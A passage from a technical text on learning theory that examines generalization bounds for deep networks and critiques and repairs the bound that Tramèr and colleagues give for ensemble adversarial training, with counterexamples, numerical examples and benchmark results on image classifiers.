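If a class can produce every possible pattern of errors on the sample, then for any series of coin tosses it contains a model that errs exactly where the coin shows plus. On average, half the tosses show plus, so the complexity of the loss class is at least one half. The penalty is twice the complexity, so the bound on the error rate is at least 100% even if the trained model makes no training errors.

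Large networks come close to this. Chiyuan Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the networks still reached zero training error. When trained on the true labels, the same networks classified most new images correctly. Rademacher complexity can't explain the difference, because the network class and the images are the same in both cases.

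Counting the models in a class gives no better a bound for large networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, derives bounds for finite classes without using Rademacher complexity. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that one model's average loss on the sample is far from its risk, and adding up these probabilities covers all M models. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap on m examples is at most $\sqrt{\ln(2M/\delta)/2m}$ for every model. This is 0.008 for 1,000 models and 100,000 examples, which is tighter than the 0.03 above. But a ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights. If each takes 32 bits, there are about 2 to the power of 374 million possible networks, and the formula gives about 51 with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Reducing the bound to 1 would take about 130 million images.

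Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that removing the many networks in H that training never returns may not give a useful bound. (Uniform convergence means a guarantee for every model in a class at once, like the ones above.) In one of their examples, the inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, and each input is labelled by its sphere. A trained network does well on fresh inputs. They then move each training input to the other sphere and switch its label, and the network gets these wrong, even though the altered data have the same distribution as an ordinary sample. A uniform guarantee must also cover this network on the altered sample, so the guaranteed gap is close to 1 even if the class contains only networks that training would return.

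Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) observe in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* that earlier bounds for attacked networks have the same limitation and exceed 100% for modern models.

Norm-based bounds try to measure a network by the size of its weights instead of their number. *S2O* (2026), which develops a training method for robust networks, builds on such a bound by Xiao and colleagues. For a network with r layers of u units each, the penalty for error under attack is of order

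$$\frac{B+\epsilon}{\gamma}\left(\prod_{l=1}^{r}\|W_l\|_2\right)\sqrt{\frac{r^2u\ln(ru)}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{r}\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_2^2}}$$

Here B is the largest length of an input, and γ is the margin by which the network must get a training example right for it to count as correct. The spectral norm $\|W_l\|_2$ is the largest factor by which layer l can stretch its input, and $\|W_l\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights. The attack increases the bound only a little, because ε is just added to B. The product of the spectral norms over layers increases it much more. If each of 18 layers can double the length of its input, the product is 262,144.

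According to *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), bounds from Rademacher complexity and related measures often grow exponentially with depth or with the layers' norms. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) computed a recent norm-based bound for two ordinary networks. The bound was about 300 million per cent for a network with 0.50% test error on MNIST, and about 4 × 10²¹ per cent for a ResNet-18 with 5.84% test error on CIFAR-10. They attribute these large bounds to the usual training loss, which keeps pushing the weights up.

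### Bounds below 100%

The bounds that do give useful numbers avoid a penalty for the whole class. PAC-Bayes bounds are the oldest of these for deep networks, and they apply to a network with random weights. Their penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of the weights after training and a distribution that the researcher fixed without using the data used to compute the bound. This divergence measures how far training moved the weights. Dziugaite and Roy bounded the error on MNIST at about 17% in 2017, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reduced the bound to about 2.3% by 2021.

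Bazinet and colleagues instead train a second network, the surrogate, that is easier to certify. The original network's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate at which the two networks disagree, and measuring disagreement requires only unlabelled images. Their best surrogate was an ordinary network trained on a random part of the data, so that the rest could serve as a test set.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, train networks on four fifths of the data and hold out the remaining fifth for testing. A nearest-neighbour classifier then labels each held-out image using the network's last hidden layer. The bound is the sum of three terms, each with an allowance for chance: the classifier's error, its disagreement with the network, and that network's disagreement with the final network trained on all the data.

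| Bound | MNIST bound (test error) | CIFAR-10 bound (test error) |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based, computed by Bazinet and colleagues | about 3 × 10⁸% (0.5%) | about 4 × 10²¹% (5.8%) |
| Bazinet and colleagues, PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.8% (0.5%) | 28.1% (5.8%) |
| Bazinet and colleagues, best surrogate | 1.8% (0.5%) | 17.4% (5.8%) |
| Göring and colleagues, best network | 2.6% (0.6%) | 12.4% (4.3%) |

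On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Göring and colleagues obtained a bound of 44.6% for a network with 19.4% test error. Their results also show that a network's size does little to determine the bound. When they applied the nearest-neighbour classifier to a fixed ResNet-18, the CIFAR-10 bound was 20.1% if the network had been trained on another data set and 65.8% if its weights were random, although both networks have the same number of weights.

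None of these bounds is tighter than one computed from an ordinary test set. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) acknowledges that the best PAC-Bayes bounds are significantly weaker than estimates from a train/test split. If a network misclassifies 4.3% of 10,000 test images, elementary statistics gives an upper bound of 4.7% on its true error rate with 95% confidence, compared with the bound of 12.4% in the table.

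A developer can use the same method for the training attacks by holding back some images and attacking them with the same fixed procedure. This gives a tight estimate of the error on those attacks, with no penalty for the size of the model class because the network is already fixed. It does not change the discrepancy.

### Bounds for adversarially trained models

The small numbers in the table are for ordinary networks on unattacked images, and Göring and colleagues state that their guarantee does not certify robustness. In an earlier workshop paper, *Computing non-vacuous PAC-Bayes generalization bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*, Mustafa and colleagues note that PAC-Bayes bounds often become vacuous under attack because the attacks raise the error on the training sample.

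Their 2024 paper gives the first non-vacuous bounds on the error of neural networks under attack, including adversarially trained ones. The method combines PAC-Bayes with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. A large enough majority guarantees that small changes to the image can't alter that answer. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 per pixel, a class that wins at least 97.7% of the votes stays the winner under any change of Euclidean length below 1. An image counts as an error if the answer is wrong or the majority is too small to guarantee it against changes of the chosen length.

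Mustafa and colleagues obtained bounds below 100% for a small network on MNIST and a 41-million-weight network on CIFAR-10, and the bounds were barely higher than the certified error on held-out images. Adversarial training lowered the certified error without noticeably widening the gap between training and test data. However, training and certifying the CIFAR-10 network took about 30 hours on eight A100 processors. The method also needed 70% of the training data to choose the starting distribution of the weights, because without this step the CIFAR-10 network did no better than guessing.

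Other non-vacuous results cover simpler models. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) covers only Bayesian linear regression. Viallard and colleagues certify weighted votes of decision trees, trained on attacked examples. They bound the average error over perturbations from a chosen distribution, the same kind of risk as the error on an attack distribution here. They prove that this average can't exceed the error under the worst permitted perturbation. The two differ by at most the total variation distance (half the l1 distance) between the chosen perturbed examples and the worst ones. Mustafa and colleagues describe this distance as very hard to estimate in practice.

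## The bound for an unseen adversary and its proof

Tramèr and colleagues state the guarantee for ensemble adversarial training in words in Theorem 1 and as a formula in Theorem 5, which is in an appendix. By Theorem 1, the statement from the first section, a model that is robust to the training adversaries A₁, …, Aₖ has bounded error on an unseen adversary A* that is not "much stronger" on average. All these adversaries are black-box, meaning they have no access to the trained model's parameters.

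Theorem 5 turns this into an inequality that, as printed, is not always true. Its proof needs two conditions that the theorem omits, which are easy to add to the statement but hard to satisfy. Without them, the inequality can fail even for a model class with a single member.

### The formal statement

The learner has N training examples, N/k from each training adversary. For simplicity, Tramèr and colleagues leave out the clean images and the attacks on the model being trained, although the real procedure uses both. Write x′ for an attacked input and y for the label of the original. The theorem compares a model's average loss on the training examples with its expected loss on the unseen adversary:

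$$\hat R(h)=\frac1N\sum_{(x',y)}L(h(x'),y),\qquad R^*(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim A^*}\big[L(h(x'),y)\big]$$

The distance term is the discrepancy between each training adversary and A*, averaged over the k training adversaries:

$$\overline{\text{disc}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\Pr_{A_i}\big[h(x')=h'(x')\big]-\Pr_{A^*}\big[h(x')=h'(x')\big]\Big|$$

This formula uses the probability that two models agree, whereas the earlier definition used the probability that they disagree. The two probabilities add to 1, so the distance is the same. The models in the paper output a score for every class, and two different networks almost never produce identical scores, so "agree" has to mean that both choose the same class.

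Theorem 5 assumes that H consists of bounded functions. It then asserts that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\max_{h\in H}\big|\hat R(h)-R^*(h)\big|\le\overline{\text{disc}}+2\,\mathfrak R_N(H)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

Here $\mathfrak R_N(H)$ is the average Rademacher complexity of H on the training adversaries, and O(…) is the square root times some constant. The error of any model in H on A* exceeds its training error by at most the right-hand side.

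Tramèr and colleagues explain the distance as a comparison of rankings, which is small if the models that best resist the training attacks also best resist A*. The formula sets a stricter condition. Suppose two models for a two-class problem each err on 10% of inputs under both A₁ and A*. If they err on the same inputs under A₁ but on entirely different ones under A*, they never disagree under A₁ but disagree on 20% of inputs under A*. The discrepancy is then at least 0.2, even though neither model's error rate has changed.

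### Deriving a correct bound

Tramèr and colleagues present Theorem 5 as a corollary of Theorem 5.2 in the domain adaptation paper by Zhang, Zhang and Ye. That paper has two versions, and Theorem 5.2 is a different result in each. In the 2012 conference version, it concerns the limit of infinitely many examples and gives no bound for a finite sample. The bound with Rademacher complexities is Theorem 5.2 of the longer 2013 version.

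That bound uses the loss-class distance. If Rᵢ(h) is the expected loss of h on the training adversary Aᵢ, the distance is

$$D(A_i,A^*)=\max_{h\in H}\big|R_i(h)-R^*(h)\big|$$

It is an example of an integral probability metric, the general name for the largest change in expectation over a class of functions. The functions here are the losses of the models in H, each of which takes a labelled example and returns a number. Call this class of functions F. Zhang and colleagues let the learner give each source a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. With Nᵢ examples from source i and losses between 0 and 1, their theorem is that with probability at least 1 − δ

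$$\max_{h\in H}\Big|\sum_i w_i\hat R_i(h)-R^*(h)\Big|\le\sum_i w_iD(A_i,A^*)+2\sum_i w_i\mathfrak R^{(i)}(F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2}\sum_i\frac{w_i^2}{N_i}}$$

Here $\hat R_i(h)$ is the average loss on the sample from source i, and $\mathfrak R^{(i)}(F)$ is the complexity of F on a sample of that size.

The proof is short for equal weights and equal sample sizes, which is the case in Theorem 5. Let $\bar R(h)$ be the average of R₁(h), …, Rₖ(h), the expected loss on the training adversaries taken together. By the triangle inequality,

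$$\big|\hat R(h)-R^*(h)\big|\le\big|\hat R(h)-\bar R(h)\big|+\big|\bar R(h)-R^*(h)\big|$$

The first part is sampling error, which the ghost-sample argument of the previous section bounds with one change. Each ghost example must come from the same attack as the real example it is paired with, so that swapping the two leaves the expectation unchanged. Replacing one example still changes the average by at most 1/N. With probability at least 1 − δ, the first part is therefore at most $2\mathfrak R_N(F)+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2N}$ for every model at once, where $\mathfrak R_N(F)$ is the complexity on the pooled sample of N examples. Zhang and colleagues use a separate complexity for each source's smaller sample, which can only make the bound larger.

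The second part involves no sampling. An average of differences is at most the average of their sizes, so

$$\big|\bar R(h)-R^*(h)\big|\le\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|R_i(h)-R^*(h)\big|\le\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}D(A_i,A^*)$$

which completes the proof.

Averaging the distances can make the bound looser than necessary. Suppose an unseen attacker A* chooses between the two training attacks at random, with equal probability, for each image. Every model's expected loss on A* is then its average expected loss over the training attacks, so the true gap is zero, but the average distance is half the distance between the two attacks. The distance from A* to an equal mixture of the training attacks is zero, and the same proof works with that distance instead.

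Tramèr and colleagues write that the theorem extends easily to the data they left out, namely clean images and attacks on the model being trained. This is right for clean images, which are another source, but less clear for the attacks, because the sampling argument needs attacks that stay fixed while the model varies.

Getting from this bound to Theorem 5 requires replacing F with H in the penalty and the loss-class distance with the discrepancy. The first replacement keeps the bound valid when there are two classes, written −1 and +1. The 0–1 loss is then (1 − y·h(x))/2. Multiplying a random sign by y gives another random sign, so the complexity of F is at most half the complexity of H plus half the expected absolute value of an average of N random signs. This expected absolute value is at most the complexity of H, because even a single model matches random signs that well by chance. Hence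 $\mathfrak R_N(F)\le\mathfrak R_N(H)$. With more classes or another loss, it is safer to keep F.

### From the loss-class distance to the discrepancy

The second replacement is where Theorem 5 goes wrong. Let fᵢ be the labelling function for Aᵢ and f* the one for A*. Zhang and colleagues relate the two distances by

$$D(A_i,A^*)\le\text{disc}(A_i,A^*)+Q$$

$$Q=\max_{h\in H}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{A^*}\big[L(h(x'),f^*(x'))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{A^*}\big[L(h(x'),f_i(x'))\big]\Big|$$

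Q is the largest change in any model's loss on the inputs of A* when fᵢ, rather than f*, labels those inputs. It is zero if fᵢ and f* are the same function.

To derive the inequality, change one thing at a time. Moving from Aᵢ to A* while keeping the labels of fᵢ changes the loss of h by

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{A_i}\big[L(h(x'),f_i(x'))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{A^*}\big[L(h(x'),f_i(x'))\big]\Big|$$

Changing the labels from fᵢ to f* then adds at most Q. The displayed expression has the form of the discrepancy, with fᵢ as the second model of the pair. The discrepancy is a maximum over pairs of models in H, so it is sure to cover the pair (h, fᵢ) only if fᵢ belongs to H. Zhang and colleagues treat fᵢ as a member of H in their derivation but do not list this as an assumption.

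Replacing the loss-class distance with the discrepancy alone therefore requires two conditions, neither of which appears in Theorem 5. The training attacks and the unseen attack must share a labelling function, which makes Q zero, and that function must belong to H (realisability).

A smaller mismatch is that the theorem allows a general loss L in the risk but defines the discrepancy by counting agreements. If each wrong answer has a loss of 5 instead of 1, every gap in expected loss becomes five times as large while the discrepancy stays the same. The rest of this section uses the 0–1 loss, for which the units match.

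### Two counterexamples

Theorem 5 fails when H contains only one model, h, which classifies every example from the training attacks correctly and every example from A* wrongly. The discrepancy is zero because h can only be compared with itself. With N = 100,000 and outputs of −1 and +1, the complexity of a single function is about 0.0025, so the penalty is about 0.005. The confidence term, with δ = 0.01 and the constant from the derivation, is also about 0.005. The theorem would therefore limit the gap to about 0.01, but the gap is 1. A larger constant in the O(…) term would not fix this, because that term vanishes as N grows.

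In this example, a person could label every attacked image correctly, and the same labelling function would be correct for all the attacks. Realisability still fails because the only model in H makes errors on A*.

Even with larger classes, a small discrepancy doesn't guarantee a small change in error. In the earlier example with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.45, the discrepancy between the small and the large shift was zero, yet one model's error rose from 0 to 6.25%. Redko and colleagues give a more extreme case with the full class of thresholds. In it, 500 source points and 500 target points alternate along a line, with every source point labelled 0 and every target point labelled 1. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and any interval contains at most one more point of one kind than of the other, so the discrepancy is at most 1/500, or 0.002. But a threshold to the right of all the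 points assigns everything to class 0, so it classifies every source point correctly and every target point incorrectly.

The same function labels both sets of points, but it alternates between 0 and 1 at every step, which no threshold can do. Real labels are unlikely to alternate like this, but the example still shows that Theorem 5 cannot be proved from a small discrepancy and a shared labelling function alone.

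The other condition can also fail on its own. Tramèr and colleagues note that A* does not have to respect the perturbation budget for their result to hold. Suppose a two-class problem has equally many examples of each class, and A* replaces every image from A₁ with a random image of the other class while keeping the old label. The inputs of A* then have the same distribution as those of A₁, so the discrepancy is zero for any H, however rich. Yet a model with no errors on A₁ is wrong on every example from A*. The usual definition of an adversarial example excludes this attacker because it makes the labels false, but Theorem 5 allows it.

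Limiting both attacks to a budget of ε can guarantee that they share labels. If two originals with different labels are always more than 2ε apart, no attacked input can lie within ε of both, so each attacked input has only one possible label. If the attacks have different budgets, originals with different labels must be more than twice the larger budget apart.

### Three ways to repair the theorem

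Suppose the attacks share a labelling function f and f belongs to H (realisability). The error of h on any attack is then the probability that h and f disagree. Since both are in H, replacing Aᵢ with A* changes this error by at most the discrepancy. Theorem 5 then holds for the 0–1 loss, with the complexity of the loss class in the penalty. Mansour and colleagues call this the consistent case. They derive the same inequality from an older bound by other researchers, which appears below with an extra term λ.

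The assumption is strong because, for an image classifier, it requires some setting of the weights that makes no errors on any training attack or on the unseen attack. A bigger network makes such a setting more plausible, but it also increases the discrepancy and the complexity. The labelling function f must match the same member of H on every attack. Mansour and colleagues point out that a labelling function can coincide with a model in H on the target's inputs but with no model in H on the source's, for instance if a straight line separates the classes only in the region where the target has inputs.

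Keeping the loss-class distance D, as in the bound derived above, requires neither condition. In the one-model example D is 1, so the bound on the error is slightly more than 1, which is true but vacuous. When both conditions hold, D is never larger than the discrepancy, and in the threshold example with two shifts D is half the discrepancy.

Computing D requires labels from the target, which is a drawback in ordinary domain adaptation. This matters less for attacks, because an attacked image keeps the label of its original, so anyone who can run the attack on labelled data gets labelled examples of it. But with those examples, they can also measure the trained model's error on A* directly and no longer need a bound.

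The loss-class distance also has a one-sided version that is closer to the wording of Theorem 1. It takes the largest value of R*(h) − Rᵢ(h) and ignores decreases in error, because only increases matter for a guarantee. If a developer trains on the large shift and the unseen attack is the small one, this one-sided distance is zero, because no threshold does worse on the small shift. The discrepancy is 0.125 in both directions. The discrepancy in Theorem 5 therefore penalises a much weaker attack as heavily as a much stronger one, whereas Theorem 1 refers only to an attack that is not much stronger.

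**Add terms for the best models in the class.** Theorem 8 of Mansour and colleagues takes this route for any symmetric loss that satisfies the triangle inequality. Let gᵢ be a model in H with the lowest error on Aᵢ, and g* one with the lowest error on A*. For the 0–1 loss and every h in H,

$$R^*(h)\le R^*(g^*)+\Pr_{A_i}[h\ne g_i]+\text{disc}(A_i,A^*)+\Pr_{A_i}[g_i\ne g^*]$$

The proof takes three steps:

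1. If h is wrong on an input from A*, then either h disagrees with g* there or g* is wrong too. So R*(h) is at most $\Pr_{A^*}[h\ne g^*]+R^*(g^*)$.
2. Both h and g* belong to H, so their rate of disagreement on A* is at most their rate on Aᵢ plus the discrepancy.
3. If h disagrees with g* on an input from Aᵢ, then h disagrees with gᵢ or gᵢ disagrees with g*.

Mansour and colleagues take the steps in a different order, and their printed proof ends with the disagreement between gᵢ and g* on A* instead of Aᵢ. The order above gives the theorem as they state it. This proof never uses a labelling function as a member of H, so it does not require realisability, and the attacks may even have different labels.

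The new terms are zero or small if the best model for the training attack also performs very well on the unseen one. In the one-model example, g* is h, so the right-hand side is R*(h) and the bound reduces to R*(h) ≤ R*(h). In the example with alternating points, the best models for the source and the target give opposite answers almost everywhere, and the bound is about 1.

An older bound, which both Mansour and colleagues and Redko and colleagues discuss, uses a single extra term λ. This is the lowest sum of errors that any one model in H achieves on Aᵢ and A* together:

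$$R^*(h)\le R_i(h)+\text{disc}(A_i,A^*)+\lambda$$

Neither bound is always better. Mansour and colleagues show that their bound, Theorem 8, can be tighter by a factor of up to about three when even the best models make many errors. With one model and one labelling function, Theorem 8 gives R*(h) plus the discrepancy, while the older bound adds 2Rᵢ(h) to that. The older bound has the advantage of using the ordinary training error, whereas Theorem 8 uses the rate of disagreement with a model that may be unknown.

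### Why some extra term is unavoidable

A better proof could not remove the need for a good joint model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examine three assumptions: the two input distributions are close, some model in H has low error on both, and a given input is labelled the same way under both. They prove that if either of the first two is missing, the other two do not guarantee success for any learning algorithm without labelled target examples.

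The alternating points show why closeness and shared labels are not enough. The learner receives labelled source points and unlabelled target points, and the target points might all have label 1 or all have label 0. The learner gets the same data in both cases, so it returns the same model. That model's error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. Redko and colleagues give a general theorem that, however small the distance between the distributions has to be, there are pairs of distributions on which every algorithm can fail. For each algorithm and any numbers of samples, some shared labelling gives an error of at least one half with probability at least one half. The theorem applies whenever H is much too small to produce every possible labelling of the inputs.

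The distance term is just as necessary. Suppose all source inputs are at 0.2 with label 0 or at 0.8 with label 1, and all target inputs are at 0.5. A threshold slightly above 0.5 is perfect on both domains if the target label is 0, and one slightly below 0.5 is perfect if it is 1. A perfect joint model therefore exists in either case, but a learner can't tell from the source data which case holds. The discrepancy correctly reflects this ambiguity. It is 1 because thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6 agree on every source input and disagree on every target input.

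*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) strengthens the result by adding realisability on the target alone. One of its theorems, as Redko and colleagues state it, uses a class of two models, one that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1. The two models always disagree, so the discrepancy between any two distributions is zero. One of the models is perfect on the target, the attacks share labels, and the source gives every set of inputs at least half the probability that the target gives it. A single labelled target example would show which model to use.

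Without that example, the learner has to find target inputs that also occur in the labelled source sample, because the rest of the source may have the other label. As when waiting for two people in a room to share a birthday, the number of samples needed grows with the square root of the number of possibilities, here the number of possible inputs |X|. For an error of at most 0.1 with probability 0.9, the theorem requires at least $\sqrt{0.6\,|X|}$ samples in total. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of the size used in MNIST, so the minimum is about 10¹¹⁸.

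These are worst cases, in which the labels are chosen to defeat the learner. Real photographs aren't labelled that way, so a real classifier may well do better than the theorems suggest. But no guarantee can be based on the discrepancy alone, because it would fail in the worst cases.

Reducing the distance does not remove the need for a joint model either. Some domain adaptation methods train a network to produce features that look the same on the source and the target. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example in which such features and a small source error do not lead to a small target error. In this example, the features of each class change between the source and the target, even though the features as a whole match.

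### A numerical example

Suppose a developer trains on two attacks and the chosen model has an error rate of 0.03 on the training examples. The unseen attack is at discrepancy 0.05 from one training attack and 0.15 from the other, an average of 0.10. The developer has 100,000 independent training examples, half from each attack. The class contains 1,000 models, and δ is 0.01. Assume one of the 1,000 models is perfect on all three attacks, so the first repair applies.

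As in the previous section, the complexity penalty is 0.025 and the confidence term is 0.005. With probability at least 99%, the error on the unseen attack is at most

$$0.03+0.10+0.025+0.005=0.16$$

This bound is more than five times the training error, and most of it comes from the discrepancy. With unlimited data from the same two attacks, the bound would fall only to 0.13.

The developer can get a tighter bound than the average over the training attacks by applying the bound to each attack separately. If each bound has a failure probability of 0.005, both hold together with probability at least 99%. If the model's training error is 0.03 on each attack, the nearer attack alone gives a bound of about 0.12, even though it has only half the examples. The developer does not need to know in advance which attack is nearer, because the smaller of the two bounds is valid in either case. Using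 the distance to the equal mixture would also help, since that distance is between 0.05 and 0.10 here.

The bound gets worse if the class contains no perfect model. If the best joint model errs on 1% of inputs from each training attack and 3% from the unseen one, the term λ is 0.04 and the bound rises from 0.16 to 0.20. If the same model is the best on every attack, Theorem 8 gives a bound between 0.18 and 0.20, depending on how often the trained model disagrees with that model.

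These figures all assume 100,000 independent examples, but a developer would probably run both attacks on the same images, and copies of one image are not independent. The proof still works if each original counts as one example, its loss is the average over its copies, and N is the number of originals. The table still assumes 100,000 attacked images in total and a perfect model.

| Training data | Training error | Average discrepancy | Complexity penalty | Confidence term | Bound |
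|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 originals, one copy each | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.16 |
| 50,000 originals, two copies each | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 originals, 100 copies each | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.247 | 0.048 | 0.42 |

Ensemble adversarial training can also violate independence. The attacks come from pre-trained models, and if those models learned from the same images that the developer now attacks, the attack procedure depends on the training sample. The attacked images are then not independent draws from a fixed distribution. For the theorem to apply exactly, the developer would have to train the pre-trained models on separate data.

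## Which adversaries the bound covers

Theorem 1 covers future attacks that are not "much stronger", on average, than the training adversaries. In the repaired bounds, the distance between the attacks defines "much stronger". This distance involves averages over the examples that each attack produces and over the training attacks, but not over models. The loss-class distance instead depends on the model in H most affected by the change of attack.

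### What the attacker knows

Tramèr and colleagues define three attackers by what they know about the target model. All three can draw examples from the clean distribution, and their success is the target's error rate on the images they alter.

| Attacker | Training procedure and architecture | Training data, random seed and parameters | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | yes | yes | not needed |
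| Non-interactive black-box | yes | no | no |
| Interactive black-box | yes | no | yes, with the predicted class as the answer |

Both black-box attackers know which defence the developer used. For ensemble adversarial training, they also know the architectures of the pre-trained models. A typical non-interactive attacker trains their own model and uses it to compute a transfer attack. An interactive attacker can do more, especially if the target returns a score for every class. The attacker can then estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and watching the scores, and use that estimate to run a gradient attack.

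Theorem 1 mentions only black-box adversaries, but the proof in the previous section makes no use of this restriction.

### An attack chosen after training

The proof splits the gap between training error and error on A* into a sampling error and a difference in expected loss between the training attacks and A*. Whether the sampling error is small depends only on the training sample. Zhang and colleagues draw even their ghost samples from the training attacks, so the proof uses no samples from A*. The difference in expected loss is at most the average loss-class distance for any A*, and this holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

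If the training sample is representative, the bound holds for all models and all unseen attacks simultaneously. It therefore holds even if an attacker inspects the trained model and the training data before choosing A*. The discrepancy version also allows this, as long as the perfect model it assumes stays perfect on the chosen attack.

However, the bound guarantees very little against a white-box attacker. Suppose a model has 3% error on a single training attack, and an attacker who knows its parameters finds an attack A* on which it has 90% error. The loss-class distance is a maximum over all models, including this one, so it is at least 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.87, and the bound is at least 0.90. The bound holds because the distance is never smaller than the gap between the two errors, but the attacker can make that gap as large as the permitted perturbations allow.

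An attacker who doesn't know the parameters can also be far from the attack used in training. For example, a developer might train an Inception v3 network (an image classifier) on single-step attacks computed on a different network, Inception ResNet v2, while the unseen attacker computes the same kind of attack on an ordinary, undefended Inception v3. Tramèr and colleagues measured that ordinary network's error rate as 42.1% under the first attack and 69.6% under the second. The ordinary network has the same architecture as the developer's, so it belongs to H. The loss-class distance is therefore at least the difference between the two error rates, about 0.275, however well the developer's own network resists the new attack.

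### Attacks that rank models alike

Similar rankings of models do not imply a small distance, contrary to what Tramèr and colleagues suggest. Suppose A* adds 30 percentage points of error to every model, so that a model with 5% error goes to 35% and one with 20% goes to 50%. The ranking and the differences between models are unchanged, but the loss-class distance is 0.3.

Realisability rules out this attack, since a perfect model has no errors on either distribution. But even under realisability, two attacks can rank the models in the same order and still be far apart in discrepancy. Suppose half of the training attack's images are so easy that every model gets them right, and the other half have the same distribution as the images from A*. Every model's error on A* is then twice its error on the training attack. The order of the models stays the same and a perfect model remains perfect,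 but a model with 30% error on the training attack has 60% on A*. Both distances are at least 0.3, because the discrepancy compares this model with the perfect one.

A small loss-class distance does limit how much the ranking of models can change. If the distance is 0.05, each model's error changes by at most 5 points, so two models more than 10 points apart keep their order. Tramèr and colleagues also describe the distance in terms of differences in robustness between models, which works better. If H contains a perfect model, the difference between any model and the perfect one is that model's error, so similar differences imply a small loss-class distance.

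Benchmarks show how far apart the two ideas can be in practice. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 robust models, including on six kinds of attack outside their training. For CIFAR-10 models trained to resist small changes to every pixel, the rank correlation between robustness to familiar and unfamiliar attacks was 0.98 when the new attack used a larger budget or another measure of size. It was 0.85 for attacks such as recolouring and warping. Yet accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 percentage points when the attack was unfamiliar. For another group of CIFAR-10 models, trained on perturbations of limited Euclidean length, it fell by 42 points. The line that Li and colleagues fitted for recolouring, warping and similar attacks predicts that a model with 70% accuracy under its familiar attack will have only about 27% under these. (The drops illustrate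 the problem but don't measure the distance, because the attacks were recomputed for each model and so there was no single A*.)

High rank correlations also depend on which models one includes. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of how accuracy on one distribution predicts accuracy on another, reports that the usual linear trend fails for adversarial attacks, since ordinary training gives little or no robustness. Li and colleagues report that a model trained to handle blur, noise and similar corruptions classified 96.56% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 1% under attack. Their most robust model scored 93.25% on clean images and 70.76% under attack. The class H contains every model of an architecture, robust or not, and ensemble adversarial training includes clean data as one of its sources.

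### Average error and worst-case error

The bound limits the average error over examples, so a guarantee of at most 16% error still allows an attack that always succeeds on one of ten equally common classes.

An attacker who can choose a different attack for each image can cause more errors. Suppose ten attacks each fool the model on a non-overlapping 5% of the images. An attacker who tries all ten on each image and keeps whichever works achieves a 50% error rate. A white-box attacker can run this search privately, and an interactive one needs at most ten queries per image. The combination is a new attack distribution whose loss-class distance from each of the ten is at least 0.45. So even if all ten attacks are close to the training attacks, the combination may be far from them.

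In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) measured how much worse models do on their worst attack than on average. They tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. They scored each model's accuracy on an attack as a percentage of the accuracy of a small network trained on that attack. The highest average score was 67.76, but no model scored above 3.30 on its worst attack, and every model did worse there than random guessing. Tramèr and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2017 competition, in which the winning defence classified 95.3% of all attacked images correctly, but as few as 11.8% for some attacks.

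The bound holds for all attacks at once, so it can apply to the worst attack as well as an average one. It limits the error on the worst attack only if that attack's discrepancy distance is also limited. Guarantees for every permitted change to each input need a different kind of theorem.

### True labels without a perturbation budget

A* can exceed the budget ε, because the proof compares expected losses and doesn't depend on how far an input moves. The bound therefore applies to rotated digits, even though rotation changes many pixels by more than a typical ε.

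The error rate is meaningful only if the labels remain correct after the adversary changes the inputs. Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, but the recorded label is still 6, so a model that correctly classifies the rotated image as a 9 is marked wrong.

A budget is a crude way to ensure that a change to an image leaves its correct label the same, and it excludes many harmless-looking changes. Dai and colleagues describe a more realistic problem, in which the attacker may use any change that doesn't alter how a person classifies the image. They note that the learner doesn't know how to model all such changes and has only a subset, such as those within a budget. The bound depends on the distance to the unseen attack, which is unknown when the attack is outside that subset.

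### Fixed training attacks and their average

Ensemble adversarial training doesn't meet the sampling argument's condition that the training attacks stay fixed, because some of its attacks are computed on the model being trained. It attacks half the images in each batch, alternating between attacks computed on the current model and on the pre-trained ones. The current model is the source of about a third of the attacked images when there are two pre-trained models, and about a quarter when there are three.

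Each update to the model changes the attack on it. Images attacked using earlier versions of the model therefore come from thousands of slightly different distributions, each of which depends on the data already used. If the final model misclassifies 3% of these images, that figure does not estimate its error on any one of those distributions, or on attacks against the final model.

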